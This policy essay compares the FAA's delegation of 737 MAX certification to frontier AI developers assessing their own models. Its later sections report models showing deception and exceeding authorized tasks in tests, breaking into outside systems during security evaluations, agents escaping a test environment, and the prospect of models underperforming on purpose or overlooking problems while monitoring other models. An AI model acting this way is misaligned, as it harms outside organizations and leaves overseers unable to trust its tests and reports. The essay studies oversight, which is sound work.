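In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

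Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
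- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had pollution remeasured at a sample of these plants too. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the remeasurements showed that 59 percent were above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

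The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. So the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

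Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they can't say how much of the improvement came from ending payment by the factory. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect.

A Boeing AR has a single employer, which also controls promotions and furloughs, whereas a Gujarat audit firm has many clients and can survive losing one. ARs also work beside the people whose designs they judge, and may have contributed to those designs. But they don't compete for work by being lenient, as the auditors did, and a crash would badly hurt their employer.

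The auditors' misreporting was also easier to check, because someone else could measure the same numbers again a week or two later. The critical error with MCAS was a judgment about how quickly pilots would react, and checking it would have required another engineer who understood the system. Random assignment would be hard to copy too, because the FAA could hardly send Boeing's ARs to judge Airbus designs without losing the close knowledge that was a main reason for delegating.

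Random checks would be easier to copy. The FAA already didn't tell the company which delegated findings it would review, but it reviewed too few for this to be much of a threat. One of its inspectors had reviewed the work of about 2 percent of the people under their supervision, whereas Gujarat's auditors knew that someone would check 20 percent of readings.

### Normalization of deviance

Gujarat's auditors must have known that many of their readings were false, but most of the people in the MAX record seem to have believed what they approved. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold weather had threatened the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger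 Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but it was 36°F at liftoff.

When Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster, she expected to find that NASA managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule. After going through NASA's records, she concluded that they had followed the rules. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she calls the disaster a "mistake, not misconduct".

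Some boosters had been coming back damaged for years. Each time, engineers treated the damage as an increased risk, then analyzed it, found a cause and reclassified it as acceptable. They judged the next case against that decision. Most flights had no booster damage, which made the engineers more confident that they understood the problem. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

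She gives three reasons why it lasted. First, the engineers and managers working on the boosters came to share the belief that the risk was acceptable. Second, NASA's "culture of production" made it hard to stop flying for long tests, and made people feel safe because they had followed every procedure. Third, there was "structural secrecy", in which specialization and the division of labor kept people elsewhere in the organization from seeing how serious the problem was, even though nobody was hiding it.

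Structural secrecy describes the MAX case well, because the FAA's certification engineers did not learn what its test pilots knew about MCAS. The inspector general's finding that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process also resembles Vaughan's finding about NASA.

The central part of Vaughan's theory fits MCAS less well. Engineers had not grown used to seeing the system malfunction on flight after flight, because the FAA approved the MAX before it carried any passengers. The theory applies better to delegation itself. In 1989, FAA reviewers said delegation had reached the maximum the agency could manage, but it kept growing, and later officials treated the higher level as normal. This stretches Vaughan's idea, which is about technical faults, to cover how much a regulator checks.

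### Drift toward the safety boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen describes people at work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary, with or without a series of warnings.

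When one of several safeguards fails, the others still prevent an accident, so people may not notice that they are closer to one. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable, while managers were pressing the crew to hurry. Different people had made these decisions for their own reasons, and none could easily see their combined effect.

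Similarly, two decisions about MCAS each removed some of the protection that the other relied on. Boeing's engineers accepted a single sensor because they assumed pilots would cope with a failure. The FAA official who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual thought it would almost never operate.

Drift also predicts that people will use past success to justify the next step. In 2005 the FAA defended the ODA partly by citing decades of experience with earlier delegation. But drift is very hard to disprove. After almost any accident, investigators can find earlier decisions that saved money or effort, but nobody investigates the organizations that made similar decisions and had no accident. Rasmussen drew heavily on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. The theory also does little to explain the sharp change in 2005, which the FAA made openly and over its critics' objections.

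Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people would adapt and use them up. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it. GAO's 1993 recommendation that the FAA define a minimum role for its own staff would have created a similar visible limit on delegation.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a more political explanation. *Corrupted Oversight*, by the watchdog group POGO, defines it as a regulator working to advance the interests of the industry it regulates, often at the public's expense. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* traces the theory to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. Capture can happen without bribes, because a regulator that gets most of its information from an industry can come to see problems as the industry does.

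POGO points to the career of Ali Bahrami, the FAA's safety chief. He had led the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, then left the agency in 2013 for a senior job at the Aerospace Industries Association, which Boeing partly funds. He later returned to the FAA. His career shows how regulatory capture could have happened, but not that it changed any decision.

The theory most clearly predicts that an agency's managers will overrule their own engineers in the manufacturer's favor, as FAA managers did over the rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection. But a fully captured agency would probably not have made Boeing pay a settlement in 2015 or investigated pressure on Boeing's ODA members.

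The aviation industry may have captured Congress rather than the FAA. Understanding Society's *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019) quotes Doug Anderson, a former FAA attorney, as saying that the 2018 reauthorization act "mandated regulatory capture". Aviation and Airport Development Law's *Congress Gives the Aviation Industry the Keys to the Hen House* (2019) blames Congress's 2012 act instead of a captured agency. That goes too far, since the 2012 act only required the FAA to study how to use delegation more effectively, and Boeing already had its delegated certification authority (ODA). But if the pressure came through Congress, replacing FAA managers would not remove it.

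Defenders of delegation reply that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as regulators do. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) illustrates this with the DC-10. After several accidents, airlines canceled their options to buy it and few bought its successor, and McDonnell Douglas eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete, because manufacturers also face intense commercial pressure. Managers must weigh a possible crash years away against costs they can already calculate, such as the discounts Boeing would have owed Southwest if the MAX had required simulator training.

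### Judging people instead of designs

John Downer, who studies technology and risk, argues that even an honest and well-funded regulator could not judge a modern airliner for itself. Safety rules need interpretation, he says, and people with hands-on knowledge of the machine are best able to interpret them.

Downer gives the example of a test in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running engine. The test is supposed to reproduce the worst likely impact, so the FAA had to decide how fast the bird should travel, and it chose 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, the speed limit for aircraft below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird could put less stress on the fan blades, because at 200 knots a blade is more likely to hit the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. A pilots' union doubted this. Certifying an aircraft involves a huge number of such judgments.

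Delegation is less of a problem where the government could easily do the work itself. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* mentions a Department of Agriculture rule that gave slaughterhouse employees part of the job of inspecting hogs. A government inspector can presumably still check the employees' work by examining a sample of the hogs. In Downer's view, the FAA can't do the same with a flight control system.

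According to Downer, the FAA judges the engineers. Its staff learn who is competent and honest, whose opinion other engineers respect, and whether those people have doubts about a design. Downer calls this "second-order regulation". It takes less expertise than designing the system, but the regulator has to know the engineers well.

Downer published this in June 2009, the year Boeing moved to the ODA, and was describing the older DER system. The argument is a reasonable defense of that system, but it counts against the ODA, which weakened the personal contact that second-order regulation depends on. If an FAA engineer had talked regularly with the AR who was worried about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the engineer might have heard about that concern.

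Downer probably goes too far in treating the FAA's ignorance as unavoidable. FAA engineers may never have known as much as Boeing's, but they knew enough to catch some dangerous mistakes, such as the badly placed fuel pump inlets on the 787.

### A model of lost capacity

FAA engineers learn to judge designs partly by reviewing them. If they do fewer reviews, they may lose skill, which gives managers a good reason to assign them even fewer. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how this could work.

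Let *S* be the skill of the FAA's staff, starting at 100, and *R* the number of reviews they do in a year. Staff lose a fifth of their skill each year without practice, and reviews replace it:

next year's *S* = 0.8*S* + 0.2*R*

Suppose that staff with skill *S* can do *S* reviews a year properly, and that doing that many keeps their skill the same. Managers assign 10 percent fewer to avoid delays, so the number of reviews is *R* = 0.9*S*. Next year's skill is then 0.8*S* + 0.18*S*, or 0.98*S*, a loss of 2 percent a year.

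Skill also affects the chance that a review catches a flaw, so the number of flaws caught depends on *R* × *S*. The manufacturer makes the same number of mistakes every year.

| Year | Skill | Reviews | Flaws caught (year 0 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 82 | 74 | 67 |
| 20 | 67 | 60 | 45 |
| 30 | 55 | 49 | 30 |

No single year looks alarming, because managers always assign 90 percent of what their staff can handle. After 30 years the FAA catches 70 percent fewer flaws. A manager who sees only this drop might conclude that the manufacturer has improved and that the agency can safely cut reviews further.

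If managers stop the cuts in year 30 and start assigning exactly as many reviews as their staff can handle, skill stays at 55 instead of recovering. To rebuild it, managers have to assign more reviews than staff can do properly. If they assign 10 percent too many, recovery takes about 31 years.

The size of the loss depends on the invented numbers. If unpracticed staff lose 5 percent of their skill a year instead of 20, the total loss after 30 years drops from 45 percent to 14 percent. The model also leaves out hiring and training, which could stop the decline, and resignations, which could speed it up. The FAA's Seattle office lost experience far faster between 1987 and 1993 than in the model, probably because promotion usually meant leaving certification work.

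NASA went through something similar. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the agency reduced its safety staff while shuttle flights increased, relied more on contractors for safety, and weakened its own expertise by moving many of its experts into desk jobs overseeing those contractors. After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centers were still funded by the activities they oversaw. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts died.

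### Telling the explanations apart

Some events in the FAA's record fit one explanation much better than the others, but many fit several.

| Event | Capture | Lost capacity | Drift or normalization | Downer's argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA staff delegated a 747-400 system they did not understand | Not needed | Fits | Weak fit | Fits |
| FAA managers overruled specialists on the MAX's rudder cable | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit |
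| The FAA cited past experience to defend the ODA | Fits | Weak fit | Fits | Weak fit |
| ARs' doubts about MCAS stayed inside Boeing | Weak fit | Weak fit | Fits, through structural secrecy | Fits, as a failure of second-order regulation |
| The FAA delegated the safety documents for MCAS | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The decision on the rudder cable looks like regulatory capture, but the managers may instead have come to see a known weakness as normal, because the FAA had already accepted the cable on the previous 737. Only records of their reasoning could show which explanation is right.

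The 747-400 case is easier to interpret, because the FAA staff's lack of understanding explains it without regulatory capture. It is harder to say whether the staff had lost the necessary skill or, as Downer would argue, could never have had enough. But they delegated analyses that the agency had done itself on earlier aircraft, which suggests that it had lost capacity.

The most important decision, to delegate the safety documents for MCAS, is the least useful for choosing between the theories. A captured agency might have delegated them to please Boeing, and an unskilled one because its engineers lacked the expertise to review them. The decision could also have been routine after decades of delegation. If the FAA engineer who recommended it didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful, structural secrecy explains the recommendation best, because even a skilled and independent engineer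 could have made the same recommendation with that information.

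## AI developers as overseers of their own systems

In aircraft certification, the manufacturer shows that a design complies with the rules, and the FAA or its designee decides whether it does. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, do both. They write their own safety policies, test their models, judge the results and decide what to release. As of December 2026, no US agency has to approve a general-purpose model before its release. Boeing, by contrast, still needed an FAA certificate for the 737 MAX even when its own employees were responsible for every certification plan.

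### Who tests, who judges and who decides

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

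This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a product. On the MAX, doubts about MCAS reached only the doubters' colleagues. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and no regulator had to approve either decision.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its judgments in risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published this trial report with a review by its own staff and another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

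METR was more critical of the next report, in which Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

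Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals that people did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In one section, Anthropic's model Claude reviews the misalignment assessment, a practice with no equivalent in aviation.

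On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

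The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Those conclusions were awkward for Anthropic, so its power to veto probably did not soften them much. But the reviewers checked the company's argument and had not tested the models for this purpose.

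The main reason for reassurance may not last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

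Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is a self-assessment, because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the figure among reasons to doubt the company's caution. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it ordinary business. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic is judging its own products while also letting them lead some of its research.

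The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have also tested models before release, by agreement with developers. AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network and left internet access on, as it normally did then. In 9 of 43 runs, this setup allowed the model to go beyond the test and do harm, affecting real people and organizations. AISI found the dangerous behavior and published the incident on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October.

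Anthropic had to investigate itself over four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth after gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR and noticing that its search had missed a set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. That search found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the missing incident before METR had reviewed anything, which suggests that the prospect of an outside review can make a company check more carefully.

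### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
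| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These laws mostly require developers to disclose what they do. They don't create an AI equivalent of the aircraft type certificate, and each developer largely writes the framework it must publish. The penalties are modest. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold where these duties begin.

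The Illinois audits could matter more because they will be the first that a US state requires. But if an audit only confirms that a developer has a framework and follows its own procedures, the developer could satisfy it on paper as easily as the FAA could satisfy GAO's recommendations.

The state laws may not survive in their present form. Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. Calvin argued that it would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better, and pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and had wanted a stronger version.

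### Three papers that use the 737 MAX

Researchers were drawing lessons for AI from the MAX before it returned to service. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) propose that governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete for their business. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

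Clark and Hadfield see the 737 MAX as a warning against giving regulatory work to the company being regulated. They imagine manufacturers setting up an independent safety firm under FAA supervision. The firm's staff would not take orders from managers who want to sell aircraft quickly.

Their account of the FAA contains some mistakes. They date the change from DERs to the ODA to 2004, when the rule was only proposed, and the FAA still appoints DERs today. They also treat the disputes over unsuitable staff in the inspector general's 2011 audit as failures of the DER system, but the audit was about ODAs. As a result, readers don't learn that FAA engineers were objecting to people whom companies had chosen under the newer system.

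A bigger problem for the proposal is that the imagined safety firm would earn its fees from the manufacturers it regulated, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors were paid by the factories they audited. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge this danger. They discuss how credit rating agencies, after issuers had replaced investors as their paying customers, gave top ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. They propose strong government supervision of the private regulators, but that requires officials who can recognize a bad review, and the FAA had too few of them.

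In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for audits by outsiders with secure access to a developer's confidential information. They define four levels of assurance according to how much an auditor has to take on trust, and they count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first audits at the lowest level. They say that nobody can yet audit AI at the highest level, where an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

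They write that Boeing "self-certified 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX". The certification record doesn't support this. Designees don't certify an airliner part by part, and the known figures for the MAX count whole certification plans. The 96 percent probably comes from a 2019 New York Times article, *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis*, in which an FAA official said that by 2018 the agency was letting Boeing certify that share of its own work. The official was describing Boeing's work in general, a year after the FAA had certified the MAX. The figure is also unrelated to the 4 percent that Clark and Hadfield quote, which is the share of FAA delegates at suppliers whose work the agency had reviewed.

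Brundage and colleagues also present the 2016 survey's figure of 39 percent for undue pressure as if it covered all of Boeing's ARs, most of whom probably did not answer. Neither slip undermines the main argument, because delegation on the MAX was extensive by any measure and many ARs did feel pressured.

The paper's conclusion that auditors must be independent is harder to draw directly from aviation. FAA inspectors were independent of Boeing and still approved the aircraft whose door plug later blew out. Many of the paper's authors also work for organizations that assess AI systems, so they may benefit from more audits.

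In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's theory of how organizations come to accept growing risks. They look for four mechanisms in AI companies: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. The 737 MAX is their main example of eroded oversight.

Their description of the FAA is broadly accurate, including the finding that its managers overruled their own engineers. But they say that in all three of their historical cases, people raised concerns through appropriate channels and appropriate processes overruled them. This fits the dispute over the MAX's rudder cable better than it fits MCAS, where colleagues talked an AR out of a concern that never reached the FAA. They also say that each change to MCAS came with an assessment, but according to the House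 staff, Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis in 2016.

Barkett and colleagues admit they have no proof that AI companies are drifting. Changes in safety policies could mean that a company is lowering its standards or that it is learning. They suggest checking whether the changes follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest drift. Anthropic's recent record gives some evidence for each. The company dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance of safety, a change Amodei defended as necessary flexibility. It also raised its estimate of misalignment risk, which a company only lowering its standards would have had little reason to do.

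### Five measures from aviation

Some of the measures that investigators used on Boeing and the FAA can also be applied to AI developers:

| Measure | Boeing and the FAA | Frontier AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks done by the developer | 87% of the MAX's certification plans in November 2016, then 100% | No data |
| Outside reviewers | About 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office in 2019 | Six METR staff at Anthropic; two researchers at OpenAI for three weeks; no counts found for most developers |
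| Who appoints them | The FAA hired its own engineers; Boeing chose its ARs, subject to FAA review | Developers decide which outsiders to admit |
| Whether staff can speak to the authority directly | Mostly through Boeing on the MAX; by right since the 2020 act | No licensing authority to call, but California protects whistleblowers |
| What the developer need not disclose | Internal analyses that no rule required | Most confidential evidence |

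Nobody can calculate the first measure for AI, because there is no agreed list of checks to count, as there was for the FAA under aviation rules. Brundage and colleagues offer only a rough judgment that outside assessors put in a fraction of the effort of the best internal teams. Even if a percentage were available, it would be as easy to misread as the aviation figures were.

The number of reviewers is easier to estimate, at least for two companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half people over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. The 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office would have worked 264 person-weeks in eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes a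 smaller exercise, in which two outside researchers spent three weeks at OpenAI, or six person-weeks.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because METR was studying a single question while the FAA's office had to cover everything Boeing certified. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, with company hardware and desks. Six people with that much access may learn more than a larger team reading documents. Calculating a ratio like Boeing's 62 ARs per FAA engineer would also require a count of the developer's employees who do safety checks, and no such count turned up for any developer.

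AI developers choose their own overseers, as Boeing chose its own ARs, and no agency reviews the developers' choices. Anthropic gives METR free use of its models but does not otherwise pay it, so METR lacks the Gujarat auditors' most obvious reason to be lenient, which was that the firms they audited paid them. METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Illinois could change this arrangement, depending on how freely it lets developers choose their auditors.

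Employees of AI companies have talked to outside reviewers. METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, and the two researchers at OpenAI interviewed roughly a dozen people. But METR can't refuse a certificate, and an employee who wants to stop a release can't call anyone who has that power. There also seems to be no published survey of AI safety staff like Boeing's 2016 survey or MITRE's at the FAA. Several researchers who left OpenAI have publicly criticized its priorities. Like Boeing's whistleblowers, they can describe what they saw but not how common it was.

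The record on disclosure is mixed. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about research acceleration, to keep it from competitors. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version left out.

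Redaction can also change the message. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, but would have led readers to think the company was further from a threshold than its own figures suggested. This impression was less dangerous than the one Boeing gave with its outdated description of MCAS.

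Unlike Boeing with MCAS, Anthropic showed the fuller version to an outsider, who then published the difference. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also credits the August report with disclosing much that Anthropic could have withheld. One episode it covers involved agents with unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

### How far the comparison holds

The FAA delegated a power it already held, but most governments have never had a comparable power over AI. Two of the four claims about the MAX, that delegation grew gradually and that the regulator lost the ability to check the manufacturer's work, therefore have no direct counterpart. AI developers did not take over testing from a government laboratory, and most governments never hired engineers to do that testing. This makes the MAX less useful for predicting what will happen to AI oversight, because there was no earlier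 period of close supervision from which it could decline.

It also leaves governments in a weaker position than the FAA was in. After the crashes, the FAA could withhold Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates because the law already required those certificates. A government worried about a new model would have to find some other legal basis, pass a law or persuade the developer. The FAA's experience suggests that regulatory capacity is slow to build even with money and legal powers, so building it is more urgent for governments that have no starting point.

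AI also lacks agreed design standards. An AR could check a flight control system against a written rule, but a reviewer of an AI risk report mostly must judge whether the developer's argument is convincing. Developers set many of the thresholds themselves, and Anthropic changed two of its own between its February and August reports, including the one for automated research. This makes self-assessment riskier than it was at Boeing, which could not rewrite federal regulations during a project.

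However, standards can be wrong, as the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times was. If governments set AI standards before anyone understands the technology well, reviewers could confirm compliance with the wrong test. The aviation example supports having standards but also revising them when evidence contradicts them.

No permanent body investigates AI accidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. Much of what the public knows about MCAS comes from investigators who could obtain Boeing's emails, minutes and test results. After an AI incident, the developer often writes the main account itself. Anthropic did so after its four break-ins, and OpenAI did so after a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barkett and colleagues recommend an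 independent investigator like the safety board, along with anonymous incident reporting.

The lack of an independent investigator for AI failures makes the lesson considerably stronger. If only Boeing had investigated, it would have taken far longer to learn that authorized representatives (ARs) knew about the 2012 simulator test. A false account of an AI failure could also last longer than one of a crash, because a crash leaves wreckage and a flight recorder, while a model's misbehavior may leave only logs that the developer controls.

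AI changes much faster than aircraft do. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX. METR published its November review sixteen weeks after the date of the models it assessed, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors usually get a few weeks, and often only days. They want auditors to monitor developers continuously and to withdraw a conclusion once its assumptions no longer hold.

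Speed has some safety advantages. A developer can change or withdraw a model quickly, whereas Boeing took about 20 months to return the redesigned MAX to service. Frequent releases also give testers many chances to find problems before they become serious. The first fatal MAX accident the FAA could learn from was the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people, but AI developers and governments have already seen several incidents that did limited harm. This gives some reason for optimism, provided that people outside the company hear about the incidents.

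AI's role in its own oversight has no parallel at Boeing, since a flawed aircraft can't write a misleading test report. A misaligned model might perform badly on purpose in a test, or overlook a problem when it reviews another model's transcripts, and Anthropic's August report treats deliberate underperformance as a possible route to catastrophe. Models may still have to do such work, because people can't read 481 million transcripts. But if the reviewing model shares the faults of the model it checks, its approval adds less assurance than a second engineer's signature would. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk are therefore more serious than a complaint about paperwork.

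### The case for letting developers test themselves

Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, including the training data, internal results and failed versions, and they can run far more tests than a nonprofit can. Reviewers kept endorsing delegation in aviation for the same kind of reason, and the reasoning is just as sensible for AI. Barkett and colleagues agree that the expertise for evaluating frontier models accumulates in the organizations that build them.

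It is a good reason for developers to run most of the tests, but a weaker reason for them alone to decide what the results mean. When METR saw the same private evidence as Anthropic, it reached a less reassuring view of the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders with enough access can evidently add something, even if they could never have produced the evidence themselves.

Defenders can also point out that outside review has grown quickly. METR went from reading drafts in 2025 to having six people inside Anthropic a year later. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside their companies, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among its recent work. By comparison, the FAA took more than twelve years to get from a working group to the ODA rule. Developers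 are also asking for some of this scrutiny. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators continuing access and urged other companies to do the same. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that METR has too few people. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

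The argument about social ties is the weakest of these, because METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. The argument about authority is much stronger. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't delay a release. Its access also depends on a promise, and Anthropic has already dropped one set of voluntary safety commitments. Outside review is growing, which is encouraging, but nothing yet requires a developer under commercial pressure to let it continue.

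Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more sympathetic. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation and accepts heavy redaction in exchange, but wants Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. This would give elected officials the evidence without giving it to competitors, much as the House committee obtained Boeing's internal records.

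The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades because people and organizations adopt new technology slowly, and they think this gives institutions time to adapt. They also argue that safety depends heavily on how people use a model. A hospital and a bank face different dangers from the same system, and each has its own rules and regulators. On this view, who approves the model matters less, and comparing that approval to certifying an airliner is misleading.

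They are probably right about many everyday uses. An airliner has one main purpose, but a general-purpose model has thousands, and no test before release could cover them all. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people in fields such as medicine and law were already using AI at work without waiting for their institutions' approval.

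The incidents of 2026 suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better for products than for models inside the laboratory, where METR and Anthropic have concentrated much of their attention. Mythos 5 affected real organizations during a government test, and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an evaluation. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks does not protect anyone from a model that does harm while its developer is still testing it or using it for research. At that stage, the developer's own controls are often the main safeguard.

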